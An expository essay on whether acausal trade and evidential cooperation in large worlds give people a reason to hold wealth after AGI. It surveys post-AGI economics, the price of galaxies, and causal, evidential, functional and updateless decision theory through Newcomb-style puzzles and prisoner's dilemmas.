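# Acausal trade as a reason to value resources after AGI

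## Why anyone would want wealth after AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work people can do. Economists and AI researchers disagree about what private wealth would be good for after AGI. Some expect ownership to determine who gets what, because work would no longer earn anyone much. Others expect goods to be so plentiful that a fortune would add little to its owner's life. Another possible use for wealth, raised in discussions of AI and decision theory, is acausal trade. This is cooperation between parties who have no causal contact, in which each acts for the other because it expects the other to do the same. If such trade is possible, people whose own wants are already met might still have a use for more resources, even on the scale of galaxies.

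### Labour, capital and ownership

Production today needs both labour, which is human effort, and capital, which is everything else that helps to make things, such as tools, factories, data centres and software. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, uses hammers to explain how the two complement each other. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise. They argue that this is why capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent. Robots that can do everything a worker does would change this. They would not need workers to operate them and would stay useful as their numbers grew, so the share of income going to owners of capital would climb towards 100 per cent.

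Income inequality could rise a lot even if nobody's holdings changed. The Gini coefficient, an index that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.42 for income in the United States and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth, and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the coefficient for income would rise to 0.75. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reaches a similar result in a formal model, in which the distribution of income depends only on the distribution of capital, and no longer on skills, once AI performs every essential task.

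Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) concludes that labour's share of income will probably fall towards zero, even if people always want some things from other people, such as concerts by human musicians. Even a mild taste for such goods could in principle raise labour's share, because the supply of human workers would not grow with the number of machines. But machines would keep inventing new goods, which would compete with the human-made ones for people's money and time.

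Labour-replacing AI would also change what money can do. A rich person who wants something difficult done today has to find talented people, judge them without necessarily sharing their talent, and persuade them to work on someone else's project. An AI that does the same work can run in as many copies as the buyer can pay for, and the buyer doesn't have to persuade it to leave other work. Most people would also lose much of the bargaining power that their labour gives them. Today, workers can strike, founders without money can sometimes outwork rich incumbents, and a government that depends on a productive population has a selfish reason to keep it healthy and educated. A basic income might keep everyone comfortable, but it would not give anyone a way to move up, and the wealth ranking at the time of the transition could become permanent.

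Trammell and Patel conclude that readers who care about their place in that ranking should start accumulating wealth early, acquire stakes in private AI firms, take unusual risks, and save almost everything if the risks pay off.

### Why saving might still be pointless

Someone could agree that money will matter after AGI and still think saving for that time is a mistake, partly because wealth may not carry over. The economy might be centrally planned, or humans might lose control of their AI systems. If people keep control, those in charge might redistribute wealth, either to make everyone equal or to reward their friends. A war over AGI might also leave savers with nothing or kill them.

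*On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights are entries in government databases and hold only while somebody powerful upholds them. The essay points out that the Spanish had no reason to leave the Aztecs their gold, and argues that even an AI that truly cared about humanity would have little reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. The blogger Scott Alexander, replying to the essay, defended a scenario in which money survives. Companies might succeed in making AI follow a written specification that tells it to serve users and obey the law, and nobody would have time to redesign the economy during the transition. Alexander offered this as one possibility among many, which seems about right. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi lists what has to hold for present fortunes to grow into ownership of galaxies. Humans must remain the main holders of capital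 and invest sensibly while AI systems outthink them, governments must refrain from much redistribution, and everyone must respect property claims of any size indefinitely.

Some people hope that the last two conditions fail. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* criticises a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which wealth from before AGI turns into permanent rights over cosmic resources, and urges readers not to accept this as the default. Such moral objections are also a practical risk for savers, because voters may come to share them.

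The possibility that wealth will be wiped out should affect a saver's plan, even though savings make no difference in worlds where that happens. An even chance of confiscation halves the expected value of a dollar saved, while a dollar spent today keeps its full value.

Even if the money survives, personal wants run out. Someone who saves half their income today may live in a cheap flat instead of a pleasant house, and will notice the difference every day. After AGI the same sum might buy a planet with superintelligent servants, but it is hard to see what its owner could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, also by Alexander, makes the point with a joke. Even if a few oligarchs ended up with everything, the losers could expect a terraformed moon each, because one of the likely oligarchs has already pledged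 to give away a tenth of his wealth.

Someone might want a whole planet rather than half of one because more usable energy could keep them alive for longer. If a whole planet gives its owner twice the lifespan, it may be nearly twice as good. The extra matter could also become computing power for the owner's mind. This argument requires that the owner value additional years at an almost constant rate over immense spans, and that lifespan depend on wealth rather than on a right the state guarantees to everyone. It is hard to know whether anyone values years that way, because nobody has ever had to choose between living for one trillion years and living for two trillion.

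Altruistic aims take more resources to satisfy. A person who wants fewer beings to suffer, or more of them to flourish, could find a use for any number of planets. The objection to saving for these aims is that the money would face more competition later. By a rough estimate, people spend billions of dollars today to influence how AGI develops, but they will carry hundreds of trillions into the future simply by holding on to their wealth. A dollar spent now on the rules and values of AI systems is therefore a much larger share of the total than a dollar saved for later. How much this matters depends on what the other owners want. If most of them care little about distant galaxies, a small saver with unusual priorities could get a good deal from them.

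### The price of a galaxy

*If the stars were given out today* uses an estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord's paper *The Edges of Our Universe* that life from Earth could still affect 20 billion galaxies, and assumes that each has 100 billion stars. The world's total assets in early 2026 were about 500 trillion dollars. If all of that wealth were bid for those galaxies, the average galaxy would cost 25,000 dollars. A person with the world's mean wealth, about 60,000 dollars, could afford roughly two and a half galaxies.

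The real price would be lower, since many people would rather own something on Earth. It might also have a floor, because later rulers would probably declare the auction unfair and reverse it if all the galaxies together sold for less than one per cent of the world's assets, or about 250 dollars each. These prices are in present money and rest on the large assumption that it is invested and grows as fast as the world's total wealth. Trammell and Patel expect the fastest-growing firms to stay private and closed to small investors, in which case an ordinary saver could buy only a small fraction of a galaxy instead of two and a half.

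### Satiable and linear preferences

Whether cheap galaxies are a reason to stop saving or to keep saving depends on how much a person values additional resources. Preferences are satiable if further resources eventually add almost nothing, and linear if each additional unit is worth as much as the last. Some preferences fall in between, with each doubling of resources adding the same amount of value, so that the second planet is worth as much as the third and fourth together.

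One person can have preferences of both shapes. Forethought models a utilitarian, someone who wants as much well-being in the world as possible, who owns an amount of capital $K$. She spends a fraction $p$ of it on creating happy artificial minds and the rest on herself. Leaving out what she buys from human workers, her utility is

$$U = \alpha pK + 10\left(1 - e^{-(1-p)K}\right)$$

where $\alpha$, a number below 1, is the value she places on the minds that one unit of capital can create. The second term is her own consumption, which can never give her more than 10 however much she spends. If she has already spent $c$ units on herself, a little more adds value at the rate $10e^{-c}$. She should go on until this rate falls to $\alpha$, which happens at $c = \ln(10/\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ that is about 3 units. Everything beyond those 3 units goes to the minds, and every further unit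 adds 0.5, whether she owns ten units or ten billion.

Someone with linear preferences values each extra unit of wealth as much as the last, so more wealth never becomes useless to them. Philanthropy is the clearest example of how they could use it, and Forethought adds living longer and changing the brain so that it can hold more well-being at once. It is an open question whether many people have linear preferences, or would still have them after long reflection.

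It also matters who holds the wealth. A person owns a tiny share of all resources, through claims that other people must honour, and can enlarge that share by spending less than others do. A faction, such as a state, a company or a movement with common values, may own enough to decide what happens to whole regions of space. A civilisation owns everything within its reach, so it has nobody to buy more from and can save only by leaving matter and energy unused until it knows what to do with them. An argument that a civilisation should set resources aside for trade is therefore not enough to show that a person should buy shares.

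### Trade without contact

Acausal trade has none of the messages, deliveries or means of punishing cheats that ordinary trade needs. Suppose a tonne of matter in one region can make either one unit of what the locals value or ten units of what the inhabitants of a second region value, and the reverse is true in the second region. Each side gets one unit per tonne if both make what they value themselves, and ten if both make what the other values. Neither ever sees the other's work, and each is tempted to make what it values itself while the other cooperates, which would bring it eleven. Cooperation depends on each side having grounds to expect the other to act as it does, for example because the two reason in the same way or because one can predict the other. Theories of rational decision differ on whether such a link is a reason to cooperate.

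Several kinds of place may be out of causal reach. The expansion of space carries very distant galaxies away so fast that a signal leaving Earth today would never reach them, so we could affect only a finite number of galaxies. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, all possible outcomes of a measurement occur, in separate branches that for practical purposes no longer influence one another. There may also be whole universes with different laws of physics. Nobody has observed these other branches or universes, and someone who doubts that they exist has fewer potential partners, though very distant galaxies require much less speculation.

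*Universes can specialize* applies the idea to cosmic resources. In its example, someone with linear preferences wants "widgets" and has a share of all the galaxies we can reach. Our universe may be a poor place to make widgets but a good place to make "diamonds", which people elsewhere want. Everyone could then do better if each universe made what it is comparatively best at making. A commenter objected that division of labour helps only because goods can move to the people who want them, and widgets made in another universe can never reach ours. The author replied that the basic case depends on caring about what exists in other universes, and that many people will care.

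The argument applies only to people who care about what happens in universes they will never see, which narrows its audience a good deal. Trade with someone in another universe cannot give a person a longer life on their own planet, but it might bring about more happiness or less pain there, for a person who wants that wherever it occurs. People often care about events they will never witness or influence, such as the suffering of the long dead, but it is unusual to let that concern govern one's savings.

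### The argument in five premises

No single text makes the full argument for holding wealth for acausal trade. *Universes can specialize* comes closest, but it is about how to use resources after AGI, not about saving now, and it presents its whole argument as conditional on acausal cooperation working out. The case for accumulating wealth comes from economic discussions such as Trammell and Patel's. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* adds to the argument by describing a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each prefers to spend it on private pleasures, yet all would be better off if everyone funded things that they all value somewhat. One of the paper's remedies is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which means cooperating with distant agents who reason similarly, because one's own choice is evidence about theirs.

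Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. **Partners exist.** Somewhere out of causal reach there are agents who want things that we could make and who could make things that we want.
2. **Choices can be linked without contact.** What we do can bear on what they do, closely enough to give both sides a reason to cooperate.
3. **Terms can be settled.** Both sides can work out, without negotiating, who should do what and how much.
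4. **Extra resources improve what one gets.** A party that brings more to the trade gets more of what it values in return, and the gain does not soon level off.
5. **Holding wealth beats spending it now.** Money saved until after AGI does more for the saver's aims than the same money would do today.

If all five are true, someone with linear preferences has a reason to want wealth after AGI even once all their personal wants are met. The first four are enough for a civilisation deciding what to do with its galaxies, but for a person deciding whether to save, the fifth must also be true and property must survive the transition.

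A reader who gave each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the whole argument about a 17 per cent chance. Under linear preferences, plenty of expected value might remain even at that probability. But the figure is only an illustration, and each premise needs its own test because the premises could fail for quite different reasons. For example, a proof that distant agents can cooperate would not show whether a dollar does more good now or later.

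## How similar decision-makers could cooperate without contact

People who reason in the same way tend to reach the same conclusions, even if they have never met, so each can treat their own choice as a clue to what the others will choose. This is the simplest way choices could be linked without contact. The usual introductory example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

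*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who plays a prisoner's dilemma against her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and know that they reason alike. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. If the agent thinks that her choice cannot affect her twin's, she will defect to gain the extra $1,000. Her twin will do the same, and both will leave with $1,000. If she instead cooperates because she thinks her twin will reach whatever conclusion she reaches, both will get $1,000,000.

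### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published a similar puzzle, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Players who take only the opaque box win an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while players who take both win an average of $11,000. But the contents are fixed before the player chooses, so whatever is in the opaque box, taking both yields $1,000 more.

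The philosopher David Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version of the dilemma, one prisoner can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and she gets a million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand. Newcomb's problem is the same, except that her million depends on a prediction that she will leave the thousand.

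Lewis then removes everything inessential from the prediction. It does not have to come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to make it, because whether the player gets the million could depend directly on some process that would justify a prediction. The best such process is to put a replica of the player in the same situation and see what it does. The replica only has to match the player's choice a little more often than chance, and the easiest one to find is another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner.

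With these sums, the replica needs to match the player's choice only slightly more than half the time, 50.05 per cent on average, for the two ways of thinking to lead to different choices. Lewis would take the thousand in both problems, however alike the prisoners were. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, he says one-boxers see a choice between a million and a thousand, while two-boxers like him think the million is either there or not and nobody has a choice about that.

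### What each decision theory holds fixed

The two camps disagree about what to hold fixed when comparing acts. Someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed everything the act does not cause, including the twin's choice and the contents of the box, and asks which act has the best effects.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds fixed only what the agent already knows. To assess an act, she imagines learning that she has done it and revises her other beliefs accordingly. If cooperating would be evidence that her twin also cooperates, that counts in its favour just as much as anything it causes.

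Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function that other people or machines may also compute. She asks what would happen if this function gave a different output. Her own act, her twin's act and a predictor's model of her would all change, while everything that does not depend on the function would stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other almost certainly will too.

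Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in a 2009 online post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A UDT agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to everything she might observe. She picks the policy that does best according to the probabilities she had before observing anything, and follows it whatever she then observes.

### How strong the correlation must be

Suppose each of two distant parties can give up 1 unit of value to create 3 units for the other. If both give, each gains 2 units overall. If only one gives, the giver loses 1 and the other gains 3. If neither gives, nothing changes.

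Let $p$ be the chance that the partner gives if the agent gives, and $q$ the chance that the partner gives if she does not. Under EDT, giving is worth $3p - 1$ to her and keeping is worth $3q$. She should give when

$$3(p - q) > 1$$

The difference $p - q$ is the correlation gap, and here it must be larger than one third for the agent to give. If $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.2, giving is worth 1.4 units and keeping 0.6, so she gives. If $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.4, giving is worth 0.8 and keeping 1.2, so she keeps. She also has no reason to give if her partner is likely to give whatever she does. With $p$ at 0.9 and $q$ at 0.8, she can expect 2.4 units from keeping and only 1.7 from giving.

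In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) derives the general rule that the gap must exceed what the giver loses divided by what the recipient gains. Lewis's condition is equivalent. If the gap is one third, the two parties make the same choice two thirds of the time, averaged over the cases where the agent gives and where she keeps.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) assigns the same probability, $c$, to the partner giving whether she herself gives or keeps, because her choice has no causal effect on the partner's. Giving is then worth $3c - 1$ and keeping $3c$, so keeping is better by 1 unit whatever $c$ is. She would therefore keep even if the partner were an exact copy of her.

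FDT counts only the part of the gap that comes from shared reasoning. Suppose the gap is 0.5, with 0.2 due to the two parties reasoning through the problem in the same way and 0.3 due to both inheriting a generous temperament. EDT uses the whole gap, and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 is large enough to favor giving, but FDT uses only the 0.2, and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 is too small. This split is only a rough illustration, because FDT has no agreed formula for agents who are similar but not copies. With exact copies, FDT and EDT agree that the agent should give.

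UDT agrees with them in that case too, but it can recommend something different once an agent learns something about her partner. Oesterheld imagines a game played by post in which a postal worker has become almost perfect at predicting the answers. Before each player sends her card, he tells her that nearly everyone else will defect. Her own choice is then little further evidence about theirs, so EDT recommends that she defect as well. Everyone else hears similar news and also defects, which makes the prediction come true. Players who follow UDT would have a policy of cooperating whatever the postal worker says, and if they are similar enough, he would predict more cooperation.

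People may behave a little like this. In an experiment by the psychologists Shafir and Tversky, which Oesterheld recounts, 97 per cent of players defected when they knew the other player had defected, and 84 per cent when they knew the other had cooperated. Only 63 per cent defected when they did not know. Followers of CDT would defect in all three cases. People would produce this pattern if they treated their own choice as a clue to the other player's unknown choice, although the standard explanation is that they are being irrational.

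UDT also applies when an agent learns how lucky it has been. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, paying only loses $100, but an agent that follows UDT still pays. By similar reasoning, a civilisation that turned out to be richer than its partners might keep helping them.

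Followers of CDT can sometimes cooperate by committing in advance. If someone learns that a machine will copy her tonight and that she will play against the copies tomorrow, she can bind herself now to cooperate, which will cause every copy to cooperate too. Distant civilisations that already exist will not be copied from anyone on Earth, so a commitment made here today cannot affect what they do. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the method could work with partners in branches that have not split off yet.

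### Similarity in practice

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how decisions depend on similarity by giving nine large language models a one-off prisoner's dilemma and a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar the other player was. Six of the models always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, and most of these switched between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent, usually on the grounds that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven runs out of ten at a score of 80, but never at 90 or 100.

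The correlation gap depends on both the similarity score and what a player who does not match the model would do, and the models made different assumptions about the second. Most often they assumed that such a player would defect. A score of 60 per cent then means a gap of 0.6, because the other player cooperates 60 per cent of the time if the model cooperates and never if it defects. A few models assumed that the player would do the opposite of what they did, which makes the gap only 0.2. In the game where each party can give up 1 unit to create 3, a follower of EDT would give under the first assumption and keep under the second. Some models also responded to scores that were random noise. The experiment therefore shows that belief in a correlation can produce cooperation, but if two agents held that belief wrongly, they would both be cooperating by luck.

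Game theorists usually call an outcome stable if no player could gain by changing strategy while the others kept theirs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead defines stability for agents who treat their own deliberations as evidence about others who deliberate similarly. Kundu and colleagues propose a simpler version, in which a player who considers switching assigns probability $b$ to the other player switching too. In the example with 1 unit and 3, suppose both players are giving and one considers stopping. She gets 2 units now and would expect $3(1 - b)$ if she stopped, so she has no reason to stop if $b$ is at least one third. If both are keeping, she gains by starting to give when $b$ is above one third, which is also the threshold under EDT.

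### Many partners

With more than two parties, much weaker correlations can be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. In a game that Oesterheld adapts from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, each of twenty players can either give every other player $2 or take $5 for herself. With only one other player, cooperating would never be worthwhile, because she would give up $5 to gain at most $2. With nineteen others, it is worthwhile if her cooperation makes each of them at least 14 percentage points more likely to cooperate. Oesterheld argues that the number of agents in the universe may be so vast that tiny correlations suffice. If one agent's cooperation made each of a billion others 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, she could expect ten million more cooperators.

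This depends on each act of cooperation helping many parties at once. If the parties all wanted different things, so that each giver had to divide a fixed 3 units of benefit among all the others, an agent would again need a gap of one third, however many partners she had.

A large world also contains other agents who share her values, and when she gives, they are more likely to give too. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) accounts for this in a model where each agent's own contribution is negligible next to everyone else's. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of agents share her values, that the rest have one other set of values, and that all of them decide as she does. If everyone gives, her values lose 1 unit for each agent who shares them and gain 3 for each agent who does not. The deal is good for her values if $3(1 - f) > f$, or $f < 3/4$. Above that fraction,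 there are too few agents with other values for their giving to make up for the loss.

The condition becomes stricter if agents with her values also reason more like her than the others do. If her choice shifts their probability of giving by twice as much as it shifts the others', $f$ must be below three fifths. In a very large world, the size of these shifts therefore matters less than how the shift among agents with other values compares with the shift among agents who share hers.

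### From superrationality to ECL

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, gave the idea its best-known early form. In 1983 he invited twenty friends to play a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each sent in a single choice that counted against all nineteen others. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. Hofstadter argued that a valid argument must convince every rational thinker, just as everyone who divides 507 by 13 correctly gets 39. Rational players would therefore all make the same choice, and they should cooperate because each gets more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects. He called people superrational if they reason this way and count on the others to do so too.

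Most of his friends disagreed. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Even the cooperators gave reasons that had little to do with his argument. One had tossed a coin, and another did not want to be named in print as a defector. A shared problem and general intelligence were evidently not enough to make these people reason alike, which is a reason for caution about assuming a large gap between strangers.

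Identical reasoning doesn't always lead to identical acts. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, any of twenty people can claim a billion dollars by telegram, but nobody gets anything if more than one does. If all twenty claim it or all stay silent, nobody wins. Superrational players would each roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face came up. The chance that exactly one person claims the money is then about 38 per cent, and each player's chance of winning is just under 2 per cent.

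Hofstadter also ran a real lottery in *Scientific American*, with a prize of a million dollars divided by the total number of entries. Readers could enter any number of times by writing that number on a postcard. He estimated that about 10,000 readers had thought seriously about the problem. If so, each should have rolled a die with 6,667 faces and sent in a single entry only if the right face came up. But more than 2,000 people wrote in, some with numbers so large that the prize was effectively zero.

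Other philosophers applied the idea to places out of causal reach. Leslie (1991), building on Lewis, imagines having a double in the other half of the universe who always does what he does. If he wants a bird over there to die, he only has to throw a stone in the right way on his own side. He calls this "quasi-causing" the bird's death, since no influence passes between the two halves.

The AI researcher Gary Drescher developed this idea in the book *Good and Real* (2006) and in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. He argues that it can make sense to act for the sake of something the act cannot cause. He adds that the person one helps need not be the one who helps in return. An agent's decision to help a stranger may correspond to a third party's decision to help that agent, even if the stranger can do nothing for anyone. Drescher acknowledged that his argument assumes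 perfectly rational players who know that the others are rational too, and that he knew of no satisfactory treatment of people who are only somewhat alike.

Oesterheld drew heavily on Drescher's account of superrationality and combined the idea with the possibility of a very large universe. In one example, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with little suffering left, while an agent who loves art lives in a world full of art and misery. If the two reason alike, each has grounds to do in its own world what the other wants. Oesterheld called this "multiverse-wide superrationality". The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, now calls it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) and says it is not currently a research priority.

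Oesterheld regards superrationality as a simple special case of acausal trade. Similar agents do not need detailed models of each other, whereas dissimilar agents would have to predict each other, for example by simulation. He therefore thinks humans could practise superrationality, while most writers discuss acausal trade only for superintelligent AI.

### What ECL assumes

For ECL to work, several things must be true:

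- The world contains very many agents outside our causal reach.
- Some of them reason about such decisions as we do but have different values.
- They care about consequences, including consequences in places they will never see.
- Each side can find out roughly what the other values.
- Each side can help the other cheaply enough for everyone to gain.

Physics gives good support to the assumption of a large world, since a spatially infinite universe would be enough. The assumption that similar reasoners have different values is harder to assess, because an agent who resembled us in every way would want what we want, while one who differed too much would not reason as we do. Oesterheld replies that a decision theory is a method for reaching goals, whatever the goals are. Twenty sadists who each wanted more hours of torturing people would have the same reason to cooperate with one another as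 twenty charities. He also points out that writers who agree about acausal reasoning, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, still differ in their values. Two people from the same intellectual circle are weak evidence, but the general argument seems sound. It shows that similar reasoners can have different values, but leaves open how often they do.

The link also holds only between agents who would act for the same reason. Someone who bandages a wounded arm to stop the bleeding learns nothing about whether uninjured people wear bandages. Likewise, someone who saves money for the sake of acausal trade learns very little about agents who have never considered acausal trade or who reject it. Oesterheld argues that even if 99.99 per cent of agents fall into this group, the number left could still be enormous. He thinks cooperators need not include non-cooperators in their plans. Excluding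 some cooperators as well would be risky, since similar agents might adopt rules that exclude us.

The need to care about consequences also reduces the number of decision-makers who could cooperate this way. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 24 per cent described themselves as consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, and 44 per cent favoured an ethics of duties or of character. Most of the second group probably still care about results to some extent, and would prefer less torture in the universe.

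Oesterheld expects only weak evidence about what distant agents value, based on how evolution and culture shape minds. An agent without even this evidence might be willing to cooperate but not know what to make for them.

### Changing one's mind at the last moment

Suppose that $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.1. An agent who gives can expect 1.7 units. She might hope to get 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 units by deciding to give, so that her partner probably decides to give as well, and then keeping her unit after all. But 0.9 is the chance that the partner gives if the agent really does give. If she keeps her unit, the chance is 0.1, and she can expect only 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 units. Her partner can think of the same trick, and is likely to use it when the agent does.

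Hofstadter illustrates this with a pile of sealed envelopes containing other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. A player who is about to seal in her own answer, 49, checks it and changes it to 39. This doesn't change the answers in the other envelopes, but it gives her better grounds to think they are 39. Similarly, a late switch from cooperating to defecting doesn't change the choices in the other envelopes, but it should change what she expects them to be.

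Making an exception for oneself fails for the same reason. A player called Dennis might decide that the rational policy is to cooperate unless one's name is Dennis. He favors this policy because it benefits him, and a player called Dana has the same kind of reason to exempt herself.

A more elaborate trick would be to become an agent who always does the opposite of what the others do. Oesterheld replies that an agent whose choices are not correlated with anyone else's gains nothing from this, because she could defect without it. If her choices are correlated with those of others, her decision to change herself is evidence that they are changing themselves too. The trick also cannot work for everyone, because if Ann always does the opposite of Bob, and Bob always does the opposite of Carol, then Ann and Carol always make the same choice.

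A causal decision theorist will object that the agent may as well keep her unit at the last moment, because the partner's choice is already settled by then. If that is right, it applies equally at the start, and she never had a reason to plan on giving. A late change of mind could escape the correlation if it came from something that has no counterpart in the partner, such as a sudden whim. Acting on the whim would gain her 1 unit without giving her any evidence about the partner's choice. But she cannot plan to have one, because the partner shares the kind of reasoning she would use to plan it.

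## Whether correlation is a reason to act

A causal decision theorist can accept that distant agents' choices are correlated with hers and still see no reason to give. Suppose someone on Earth gives up 1 unit, and her doing so is evidence that a civilisation beyond causal reach is producing something she values. On the causal view, she has learned something encouraging about that civilisation but hasn't made it more generous, because it would have behaved the same way if she had kept her unit.

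An act that causes a good outcome is usually also evidence of it, so the difference between causing an outcome and being evidence of it is easy to miss. Someone who takes an effective medicine causes her recovery and also gets evidence that she will recover. But when an act and an outcome have a common cause, the act can be evidence of the outcome without causing it.

### The smoking lesion

The standard example is the smoking lesion. In a version by the philosopher Andy Egan, Susan enjoys smoking and knows that smokers get lung cancer more often than nonsmokers. She also knows that smoking itself is harmless. The correlation exists only because some people have a lesion that tends to cause both smoking and cancer.

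Suppose that 80 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers have the lesion, and that everyone who has it gets cancer. For Susan, smoking is worth 1 unit and cancer is worth −10. If she treats her choice as evidence about the lesion, the expected value of smoking is 1 − 8 = −7 and that of abstaining is −2, so she abstains. But whether or not she has the lesion, smoking leaves her 1 unit better off. If everybody abstained for her reason, just as many people would get cancer, and nobody would have the pleasure of smoking.

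Most people agree that Susan should smoke. If evidential decision theory (EDT) required her to abstain, that would be a good reason to distrust it in the case of distant civilisations too, since giving up a unit because of what that choice indicates looks like the same mistake.

Defenders of EDT, including the philosophers Ellery Eells and Arif Ahmed, reply that Susan can follow the theory and smoke. The lesion must influence her choice, presumably by giving her an urge to smoke, which she can notice before she decides. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence, the "tickle" being the urge. Suppose that 80 per cent of people with the urge have the lesion, whether or not they give in to it. Once Susan notices the urge, smoking is no further evidence that she has the lesion. She expects −7 from smoking and −8 from abstaining, so she smokes.

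Ahmed's point is that EDT uses the agent's own probabilities, given all she knows, and these can differ a lot from the frequencies in a population. Even Schwarz, who favours causal decision theory (CDT), accepts in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that Ahmed and others have convincingly shown that a medical case would have to be highly unusual to be a problem for EDT. The lesion would have to work without producing any desire or belief that Susan could detect, and it is doubtful whether smoking would then be her decision.

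### Whether self-knowledge removes the correlation with strangers

The tickle defence protects EDT from the lesion objection, but it also weakens the case for acausal trade. The agent in the previous section had a correlation gap that came partly from an inherited generous temperament and partly from shared reasoning. If she already knows that she is generous, she has taken that into account in judging how generous her partner is likely to be, and her temperament gives her no further evidence when she gives. Only the part of the gap that comes from shared reasoning is left, and it is too small to justify giving. EDT then recommends keeping her unit, as functional decision theory (FDT) does, so the two theories differ less about people who know themselves well.

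Correlation that comes from shared reasoning is harder to remove. An agent facing her psychological twin could know all her own desires and beliefs and still not know what she will decide. When she decides, she learns what her twin decides too. The correlation would disappear only if she knew her decision before making it. People rarely do, but a machine might. The AI researcher Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill (2019), *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, warns of big problems in applying EDT to computer programs that can prove too much about their own actions.

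A person's choice may have little correlation with the choices of distant strangers once she accounts for what she already knows about herself. She can observe many of the traits that would make a distant civilisation resemble hers, such as curiosity or an interest in decision theory. If she has believed for years that she should cooperate with distant agents, she already has most of the evidence that this belief provides about them. Acting would still give her evidence about whether others who accept the argument act on it. She could learn a lot from this, since many people accept demanding arguments and do nothing, but nobody knows how much correlation remains.

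### Where the causal view struggles

CDT also has awkward cases. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a deterministic program that receive exactly the same inputs. Whatever one does, the other does too, so if one writes a word on its whiteboard, the same word appears on the other's, even if they are light years apart. Carlsmith finds this extremely weird, but still concludes that we should reject CDT.

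Ahmed gives a case that doesn't involve a twin. You can take one of two bets on the proposition that the past causes you to take the second bet. The first bet wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. You can't influence the past, and the first bet pays $9 more whatever the past was like, so Ahmed argues that a follower of CDT must take it. But anyone who takes the first bet loses $1, because the proposition is then certain to be false, while anyone who takes the second wins $1. Some causal theorists have amended their theory to avoid this result, and others doubt that someone betting on what the past will make her do has a real choice.

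Both cases involve perfect correlation, so a causal theorist might concede them and still refuse to give anything to strangers. But if certainty that a twin will do the same is a reason to cooperate, it is hard to see why a 99% chance would be no reason at all. Accepting that imperfect correlation can be a reason still would not show that the correlation with any actual stranger is strong enough to justify giving them something.

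### When two processes run the same procedure

FDT seems to offer a way to count the twin's choice while ignoring the lesion. Soares and Levinstein argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that the correlation between twins is not spurious, because both run the same algorithm, so someone who controls what the algorithm does controls it in both places. Soares (2022) makes a more modest claim in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*. He thinks that his decision procedure, which may be running in several places at once, has this control over the past, but that he as a whole person does not. On this account, the causal theorist is right that no person on Earth causes anything in an unreachable galaxy, but wrong to assume that the person is what matters.

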